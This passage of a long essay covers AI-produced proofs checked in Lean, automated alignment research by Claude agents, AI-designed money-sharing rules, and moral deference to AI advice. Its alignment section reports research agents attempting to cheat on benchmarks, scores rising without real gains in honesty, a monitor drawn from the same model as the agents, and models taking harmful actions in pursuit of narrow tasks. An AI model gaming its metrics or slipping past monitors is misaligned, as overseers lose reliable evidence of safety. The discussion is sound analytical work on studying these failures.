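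In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the claim is probably correct, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

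On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on a separate question, claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody could fully check the paper.

### An older dispute about four colours

Long before AI could write proofs, mathematicians argued about proofs that were too long to read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all maps to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours.

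The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He argued that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it holds. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment in which a machine had run and given a certain result.

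Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to trust one genius, Simon, so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" is an appeal to authority of the same form, and that the two differ in how much evidence there is that the authority is reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On that view, better ways of checking can replace it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in Coq, another proof assistant, including the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand. Doubt about its correctness mostly disappeared, though the proof was no easier to survey.

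Teller's reply seems right about correctness. An AI model that produces a theorem without a proof is in Simon's position, and its past successes are the only reason to believe the theorem. A Lean proof removes the need to trust the model. Readers still have to rely on a machine to some extent, but what they rely on is a small program that outsiders can read, rewrite and rerun. Accepting a long human proof similarly means relying on the referees' attention.

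#### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a wish to know why the theorem is true, rather than doubt about whether the proof was correct.

William Thurston's career gave him a reason to worry about answers arriving too fast. As a young man he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field. He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers had given people results without the way of thinking that produced them.

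Some readers of AI proofs describe a similar frustration. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann argument that Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without that expertise. Maynard was more mildly disappointed. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and he said mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true.

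Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that understanding is the goal but defends the release. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Once people know that a proof exists, they know their search has an end, and they can analyze the machine's proof while others use the theorem.

This has worked before. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult theorem of his own and asked for help checking it. Slides from Lean (2026) recount that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the software to a guide through a jungle. The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. Later mathematicians cut the number of cases to 633, but after fifty years there is still no proof that a person can follow without a computer. An explanation may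 never come, but withholding a checked theorem until one does would deny it to everyone who could use it and wouldn't obviously help anyone find the explanation sooner.

Thurston's worry is a better argument about how to reward mathematicians. If the credit goes to whoever first produces a certificate, fewer people will spend years making sense of it. Lean also can't check whether a proof credits earlier work. According to Scientific American, experts who read an earlier collection of results from OpenAI's Astra model found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

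### Which uses a check permits

Anyone can use a checked theorem as a premise, whether or not they understand the proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. They rely only on its statement, which the community has certified, so they now hold without the assumption.

People who have checked a proof without understanding it can rely only on the exact statement it proves. For example, you can test whether a number *n* is prime by running a quick calculation with every whole number up to 2(ln *n*)², which is about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. If *n* passes them all and the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis holds, *n* is prime. Alpöge says the same method proves the generalised version, but the statement of 21 November certifies only the original. Someone who relies on the test should look for a separate certificate for the generalised version, even if one is likely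 to exist.

A proof that an algorithm is correct justifies using it only on the kinds of number the proof covers. AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works for matrices modulo 2 but not for the ordinary numbers in a spreadsheet. A programmer who wants to use Strassen's method for engineering calculations still has to test its rounding errors and its speed.

Conclusions about the physical world also need further evidence. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down shows a limit of the equations and gives an engineer no reason to redesign an aircraft. The same is true of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof that the theory is mathematically sound after confirming that the Lean version matched the problem. They "do not claim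 to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, called the result an important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments well.

A certificate for one result also does not carry over to the next. A model with 156 sound Lean proofs has shown that it can do excellent mathematics, so its other manuscripts are worth reading, but this record is a poor reason to build on them unchecked. It is an even weaker reason to follow the model's advice on a drug dose, where no proof checker can reject a bad step.

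## Alignment methods found by AI researchers

An alignment failure occurs when a trained AI model behaves against its developers' intentions. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's false belief even though its developers wanted it to answer honestly.

Researchers judge a fix for an alignment failure by testing the model, because no proof checker can certify that a model is honest. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found fixes for ten alignment failures and outscored experienced human researchers. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. The later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

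### Ten failures and one score

The agents worked on one failure at a time:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure |
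| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

A team of five agents worked on each failure, trying to repair it in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

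The agents could use almost any training technique and create their own training examples. They could not use material from the tests. They also could not have Claude or another stronger model write the answers, because the small model could then have just imitated Claude.

The score came from three to five *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for marking them. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the training had covered:

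gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by improving only one benchmark.

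According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team carried out each idea and scored it in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for running Claude, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

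Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas. An agent could see its score and try again, and the reported method was the best of roughly 150. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring also penalizes first attempts heavily, because a method that misses one benchmark gets a zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects.

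The most widely quoted comparison, that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, also needs care because the human figure is the average of six ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best of those six.

A fairer test would let human researchers see their scores and revise for two days, or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that revision matters more than the initial idea.

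The agents' ideas were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. AI judges rated the novelty of the winning method at 39 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. When the team accepted only proposals that a judge found surprising, the winning method's novelty rating rose to 64. That method scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in a separate audit. On power seeking, the same restriction led to a much safer model.

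### A fix for deception

The small model in the deception study, Gemma-2-2B, knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But it may say otherwise if a user promises a $200 tip for a pleasing answer, or asks it to continue a text that names Sydney. The agents' best method trains it in four ways:

1. It asks the model plain questions and keeps the model's own answers.
2. It trains the model to give the same answers when the question comes with pressure, such as the promised tip.
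3. It plants a false statement in a text and trains the model to correct it. It also puts a true statement in an identical text and trains the model to carry on normally.
4. It adds harmless instructions, for example about the format of an answer, and trains the model to obey them.

A model that saw only false statements might learn to contradict everything. To prevent this, the texts in each pair differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model has to respond to that difference. The harmless instructions are meant to keep the model from learning to ignore whatever a user adds.

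People can explain this method, and one of the human researchers proposed a very similar one. That version also trained the model to stick to its own honest answers, but concentrated on the questions where the model gave in. A researcher who understands the idea has learned it rather than copied it, and can apply it to another model without Claude.

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper giving the reasoning, data and settings for its method. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the score. The paper explains why the method should work, but doesn't show whether it worked for that reason.

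### Does a better score mean a better model?

A method can raise a benchmark score without fixing the failure the benchmark is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues showed this by having agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

#### Tests the agents had not seen

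For each of the ten failures, the team kept one benchmark hidden, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it every time. That is good evidence against memorisation, but the hidden benchmarks were deliberately similar to the visible ones. The hidden benchmark for power seeking, for example, used unseen games from the same collection.

A harder check used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns. A judge then rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The winning methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure.

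The improvement varied widely. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86% of the distance to a perfect 1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception method from the middle of the rankings did just as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. Past a certain point, the agents were improving the benchmark score without making the model measurably more honest in new situations. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods for each failure.

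#### Larger models and side effects

The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. This test matters because a method might depend on a quirk of one small model.

The team checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the tests were so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably count as a failure. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. Anthropic's statement that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

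Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method earned 48 points, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests, which was the reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. The winning method earned 22 points.

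#### Human review

People inspected samples from every benchmark before the study began. AI monitors reviewed the methods by reading the code, checking it against the rules and comparing it with the agent's short paper. Chen and colleagues describe no routine human review of the methods, and say the agents produced far more of them than a person could check by rerunning them. The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same problems they did.

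### When the score is not the aim

AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was also what its makers wanted. A benchmark score is only a stand-in for honesty or safety, so an AI system that searches for a high score may find a way to get one without making a model much more honest or safe.

Research agents sometimes pursue the score at the expense of the task. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 proposals (2.4%), and none of these became a reported method. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the attempts because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledged that the company's models had been willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

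Mistakes in alignment methods can also spread. A Go player who adopts a bad opening loses some games and drops it, but the effects of a flawed alignment method become part of a model, which may then help to train, test or monitor the next one.

In a small test of using AI to find alignment methods, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used the Petri audit as its target throughout, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The team also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

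### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

Benchmarks help only with failures that people already know how to measure. Researchers have proposed methods such as weak-to-strong training and debate for work that judges can't assess well.

#### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. A weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model will learn the task without picking up the weak one's mistakes, as a future AI system would have to do with human teachers. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

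PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the stronger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude agents. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

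The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. They found most of the agents' ideas intuitive but called a few "alien".

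The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so 0.97 may overstate how well their methods work. Calculating that score required correct labels, but the methods are meant for situations where no such labels are available. The experiment therefore can't show that they will work in those situations.

#### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. If one argues that a new training method is safe and the other attacks a particular step of that argument, the judge has to settle only that step, which may be much easier than assessing the whole argument.

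Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, doubt that existing forms of debate are ready for alignment research (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Some disputed steps would still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The researchers consider it an open question whether these steps are easier to judge than the original claim.

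Debate also treats a claim as a chain of deductions, but a conclusion about safety combines many uncertain findings that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least one in twenty. Bowkis and colleagues leave it to future work to design and test protocols that can handle such evidence.

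### Adopt now or wait?

The first argument for adopting these methods is speed, since models are improving quickly, there are few safety researchers, and an agent can try an idea in under an hour. The methods also improve results on most of the available measures, and an earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy and some jailbreaks. Waiting leaves people using models with known failures.

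Chen and colleagues add that well-measured failures are a comparatively safe place to start, since an agent can't succeed by persuading a human reviewer. The first version of their paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks", which is more accurate because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

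The case for delaying adoption rests on errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no wish to deceive could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a new model's safety. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers spot. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

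Agents also seem weaker at research without a clear score. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton co-wrote a study of such research and found that agents gave up promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback, according to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*. The study covered only two papers.

These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. Using the deception fix on a model is a modest step if its developers keep the old version, run new audits that no agent has optimised for, and let outsiders attack the result. Outside attacks are needed because good average performance can hide a weakness that an opponent can trigger. The developers should also read the method, since a person can read the ten winning proposals even though nobody can review all 1,601.

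Relying on agents' research to declare a more powerful model safe is a much larger step, because developers would be trusting the agents' judgement about which risks to test for. Neither weak-to-strong training nor debate is yet a dependable way to check that judgement.

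## An AI-designed rule for sharing money

People often disagree about what a rule for sharing money should achieve, which makes it hard to say whether one rule is better than another. Developers who use AI to make a chatbot more honest don't have this problem, because they have already agreed on the aim. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, used votes to compare rules. They trained an AI system to design a rule that players of an investment game would prefer to the alternatives.

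### One round of the game

Four players play a ten-round game and receive coins at the start of each round. One player, chosen at random, gets ten, and the other three each get the same amount, between two and ten. Each player secretly puts some coins into a common pool and keeps the rest. The pool grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

The team compared the AI's rule with three traditional ones:

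- An *equal split* pays everyone the same.
- A *split by contribution* gives each player 1.6 times what they put in.
- A *split by effort* (the paper calls it "liberal egalitarian") looks at the fraction of their own coins that players put in. Giving four coins out of four counts as much as giving ten out of ten.

The AI's rule is close to a split by effort, but it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. The rule is a neural network with no simple formula, so the last column below uses an approximation that pays those players nothing and splits the pool by effort among the rest.

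Suppose Ruth has ten coins and puts in six. Tom, Una and Vic have four each. Tom and Una put in all four, and Vic puts in one. The 15 coins grow to 24, and the rules pay out:

| | Put in | Equal split | By contribution | By effort | AI's rule (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 of 10 | 6 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Tom | 4 of 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Una | 4 of 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
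| Vic | 1 of 4 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0 |

Under the equal split, Vic ends the round with nine coins, including the three he kept, while Tom has six. Tom therefore has good reason to stop contributing, and contributions in the real games did fall over time under this rule. A split by contribution removes that problem but leaves Ruth with 13.6 coins and Tom with 6.4. A split by effort gives Tom more, but Ruth gets back less than she put in. In real games with unequal endowments, rich players did not learn to contribute more under this rule, which left less to share.

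Under the AI's rule, Vic gets nothing back for the one coin he puts in, so he ends with three. If he had put in all four, he would have ended with eight.

### Simulated players and voters

Training the rule took about ten million games, far too many for people to play. Koster and colleagues used simulated players instead:

1. They collected several thousand records of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how much people contribute after seeing what happened in earlier rounds.
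2. They gave each simulated player a vote between two rules.
3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the AI's rule so that it won more votes against the split by effort, the strongest of the traditional rules in a simulated tournament.
4. They tested the result on new people, added the new games to the data and repeated the process.

The simulated players voted according to this formula:

chance of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.4(*a* − *b*)))

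Here *a* is the total the pool pays the player over a game under rule A, divided by the number of coins the player receives per round, and *b* is the same figure for rule B. If Tom gets four more coins over the game under rule A than under rule B, then *a* − *b* is 4/4 = 1, and he votes for A with 80% probability. Ruth would need to get ten more coins under A than under B to be equally likely to vote for it.

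The researchers gave the rule no memory of earlier rounds. This limited what it could do but made it simple enough to describe in words.

### The votes

In the tests, groups of four people played a full game under each of two rules, without knowing which one an AI had designed. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
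| Equal split | 776 | 66% |
| Split by contribution | 740 | 61% |
| Split by effort | 1,768 | 54% |
| Human referees | 219 | 62% |

(The paper gives 1,744 votes for the third comparison. The breakdown in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), adds up to 1,768, and only that number fits the study's total of 4,776 participants.)

The AI's rule narrowly beat the split by effort, but its share of the vote depended on how unequal the players were. When all four had ten coins, it got 64.5% of the vote. When one had ten and the others two, it got 43.5% of 372 votes. The paper combines this condition with the next most unequal one and reports no reliable difference between the two rules. Taken alone, the 43.5% looks like a loss, but people who have just played a game together tend to vote alike, so the 372 votes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent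 votes. The team's simulations suggested that the split by effort was already the best rule in that condition.

The human referees were 61 former players who divided the pool themselves and earned £2 for every vote they received. Compared with the AI, they were more reluctant to give rich players a low payout, and they didn't reward poorer players enough for giving a large share of what they had. But the referees had practised for an hour at most, on three simulated games, so beating them doesn't show that the AI's rule is superhuman. An economist with a month to prepare might have thought of dividing the money by effort and requiring a minimum contribution. The AI found a combination of familiar ideas that players mostly preferred to each idea alone.

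### A simpler rule that players liked better

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, studied a shared pool that can run out. It starts full, with 200 units. In each round, a manager divides units from the pool among four players, who each decide how much to return. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. If the manager divides a full pool equally and everyone returns five-sevenths, the pool refills exactly and each player can keep about 14 units a round indefinitely, while a player who returns nothing keeps 50 units immediately.

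This time the AI maximised the players' total earnings instead of their votes, and it could remember earlier rounds. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four managers. Under the manager that split the money equally, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. Another manager paid players in proportion to what they had last returned, so anyone who returned nothing got nothing and had nothing to return the next time. No game under that manager ended with all four players still taking part. The AI's groups earned about 150% more than that manager's groups and shared the money more equally.

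The team then studied what the AI had learned, partly through simulations that fed it false information about the size of the pool. It shared generously and roughly equally when the pool was full, and favoured players who returned the most when the pool was low. It often cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

From this the researchers built a rule that people could understand:

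offer = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × share based on the last return

where *w* = (pool / 200)²². With a full pool, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units it is about 0.32, at 180 about 0.10, and at 100 practically zero. Players who have dropped out therefore get another chance once the others have refilled the pool. Like the tip for the virtual kitchen, the rule keeps only part of what the AI does.

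Groups using the simple rule earned about as much as groups using the AI, and their earnings were more evenly distributed. The team then retrained the AI on the new data and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. The retrained AI produced higher total earnings, but the simple rule still produced less inequality, and it takes two sentences to explain.

In a questionnaire rather than a vote, players also rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but told those playing under the AI only that it was meant to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation may account for much of the simple rule's popularity. The test would have been fairer if those playing under the AI had received a rough summary of how it usually behaved.

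A rule that everyone knows may also be easier to exploit. If three players each return all 50 of their units, the total grows to 210, which is enough to fill the pool. The fourth player can then keep everything and still get an equal share in the next round. The rule worked well among players who had read a description of it, but they had little time to look for such openings. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the same researchers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that rules learned in this way are not guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour.

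### What a majority vote can show

If everyone in Ruth's group puts in all their coins, the pool grows from 22 to 35.2, and a split by effort gives each player 8.8. The other three more than double their money, but Ruth ends with less than the ten coins she started with. If the group voted on whether to have the pool at all, she would probably lose three to one.

In 2022, Koster and colleagues showed one limit on what a majority can take. They trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, and only 43% of 736 voters preferred this rule to the original. The rich player was protected by being able to withhold money that the others needed, so a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that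 protection.

The researchers acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority," but argue that it is less serious in their game because, as in real economies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They also suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect them. That could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly. A majority vote is a poor way to decide this, because such protections are meant to limit what a majority can do.

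The vote also depended on choices the researchers had made beforehand. Their simulated voters voted only according to their own payout relative to their endowment, so four coins swayed Tom as much as ten swayed Ruth. Training a rule to win votes therefore rewarded favouring poorer players, even apart from their numbers. The researchers based this assumption on pilot data, but in the preprint's analysis of the later votes, absolute payout was the statistically stronger predictor against two of the three traditional rules.

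Real voters were also mostly self-interested. Whether they expected to gain from a rule predicted their votes far better than whether they thought it was fair, so the result mainly shows which rule most people expected to profit from. Because chance had decided who got ten coins, nobody could claim to have earned them, and people might vote differently if Ruth's coins were her wages.

The stakes were also low. Players in Britain and the United States earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the vote affected only four extra rounds. They could try both rules before voting, whereas citizens can't try two tax systems before choosing one. Real economies also have a more complicated structure than four strangers sharing one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) addresses one part of this problem, whether an adaptive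 rule can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only locally.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) objects to the name "Democratic AI." The paper describes the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argues that democracy also needs political leadership, organisations that speak for different groups, and public deliberation. Deliberation matters most here, because people may change their minds when they hear each other's arguments. A system that adds up existing preferences doesn't allow for that, and the players in the investment game never discussed what would be fair.

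Koster and colleagues had already written that they do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should decide which policies to put into practice. In the 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues go further, accepting that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy." They cite the critics' point about deliberation and leadership, and say that AI-designed social policies are not ready for real use. They hope that language models might help people deliberate as well as vote. These substantial concessions reduce the vote to a reason for putting a rule forward for public debate.

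### Better means and the choice of ends

An AI system can find a better way to achieve a goal that people have already agreed on, and testing can show whether it has. In the common-pool game, the retrained AI is the better manager if the players all want the highest total earnings, but the simple rule is better if they care more about equality. Suppose one rule leaves four people with 100 coins each and another leaves them with 200, 120, 80 and 20. The second produces 20 more coins in total, but no experiment can show that those coins are worth the inequality.

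Choosing a training objective means taking a position on such questions. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a simulated tax planner that maximised productivity multiplied by equality. It set marginal tax rates above 50% at every level of income, and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Someone may reject this plan because they think real workers would react differently from simulated ones, which is a question about means that better data could answer. Or they may think it wrong to tax the poor so heavily even if the plan works as predicted, in which case the objective has to change.

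The methods a rule uses can also matter morally. The AI in the common-pool game cut off uncooperative players for up to five rounds, which cost them very little. A state that cut off someone's income for five months to encourage better behaviour would need a far stronger justification than higher total earnings.

### Taking moral views on another's word

An AI system could also recommend a goal, and people could accept it on the system's word. Philosophers call this *moral deference*. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) argues that adults have strong reasons not to defer to others on moral questions, even though they rightly defer on factual ones all the time.

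Hills's argument depends on moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. A letting agent might decide not to evict a family in winter because a wise friend has told her it would be wrong. She may now know that it is wrong, but if she can't see why, she won't know what to do about a tenant who runs a shop. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills also holds that an action based on deference lacks moral worth. The agent does the right thing, but not because of the family's needs. Hills's later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013), discusses other possible explanations, including that moral knowledge can't pass from one person to another and that relying on others harms a person's character.

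*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal, not bad. Someone can follow a friend's advice and keep trying to understand it. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that someone who knows a more reliable judge should sometimes defer to them, because acting on one's own worse judgement puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that deference is more troubling on moral questions than on others.

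The replies seem right about the letting agent. Her lack of understanding is a failing, but the family keeps its home, and it would be strange to risk that for her moral development. Hills's argument supports continuing to look for the reasons behind good advice more than it supports ignoring the advice.

But this argument for deferring to an adviser works only if the adviser is reliable, which is hard to establish for an AI system. We can judge a Go program by whether it wins games, but we have no comparable test for moral judgement. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that the chatbot gave conflicting answers on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Its advice swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it influenced them. Newer models may give more consistent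 answers, but that would not show that the answers are right.

People's approval is also a weak test of whether an AI's advice is correct. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. This shows that people find the advice persuasive, which makes it more important to know whether it is correct.

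A safer way to use such a system is to ask it for reasons and objections. A person who reads an argument, tests it against other cases and comes to accept it no longer has to trust the system. The players in the investment game didn't have to trust it either, since they tried both rules and chose the one they preferred. A legislator who enacted the AI's rule because an AI had designed it would be deferring to the AI on a moral question. To avoid that, she would need her own reasons for thinking that someone who gives less than half of what they have should get almost nothing back, even if they can't afford to give more.

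## Arguments for and against acting on what one does not understand

Many people who would insist on having their own reasons for supporting a tax rule accept medical treatments without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieves pain until John Vane's research in 1971. Scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, and few patients refuse an operation for that reason. Anyone who thinks we shouldn't act on an AI's advice without understanding it has to explain how that advice differs from these treatments.

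### Following a tradition without knowing why it works

Some communities rely on methods that none of their members can explain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. But the remaining cyanide would damage her family's health over years. She does best to copy her mother, even if several steps seem pointless.

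In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues reproduced this kind of progress in a laboratory. French students, arranged in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain were initially shown the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Over the chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour. The maximum possible was about 154.

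The students also had to predict which of two wheels would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged about 4.6 correct predictions out of 10, and the last about 4.5. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

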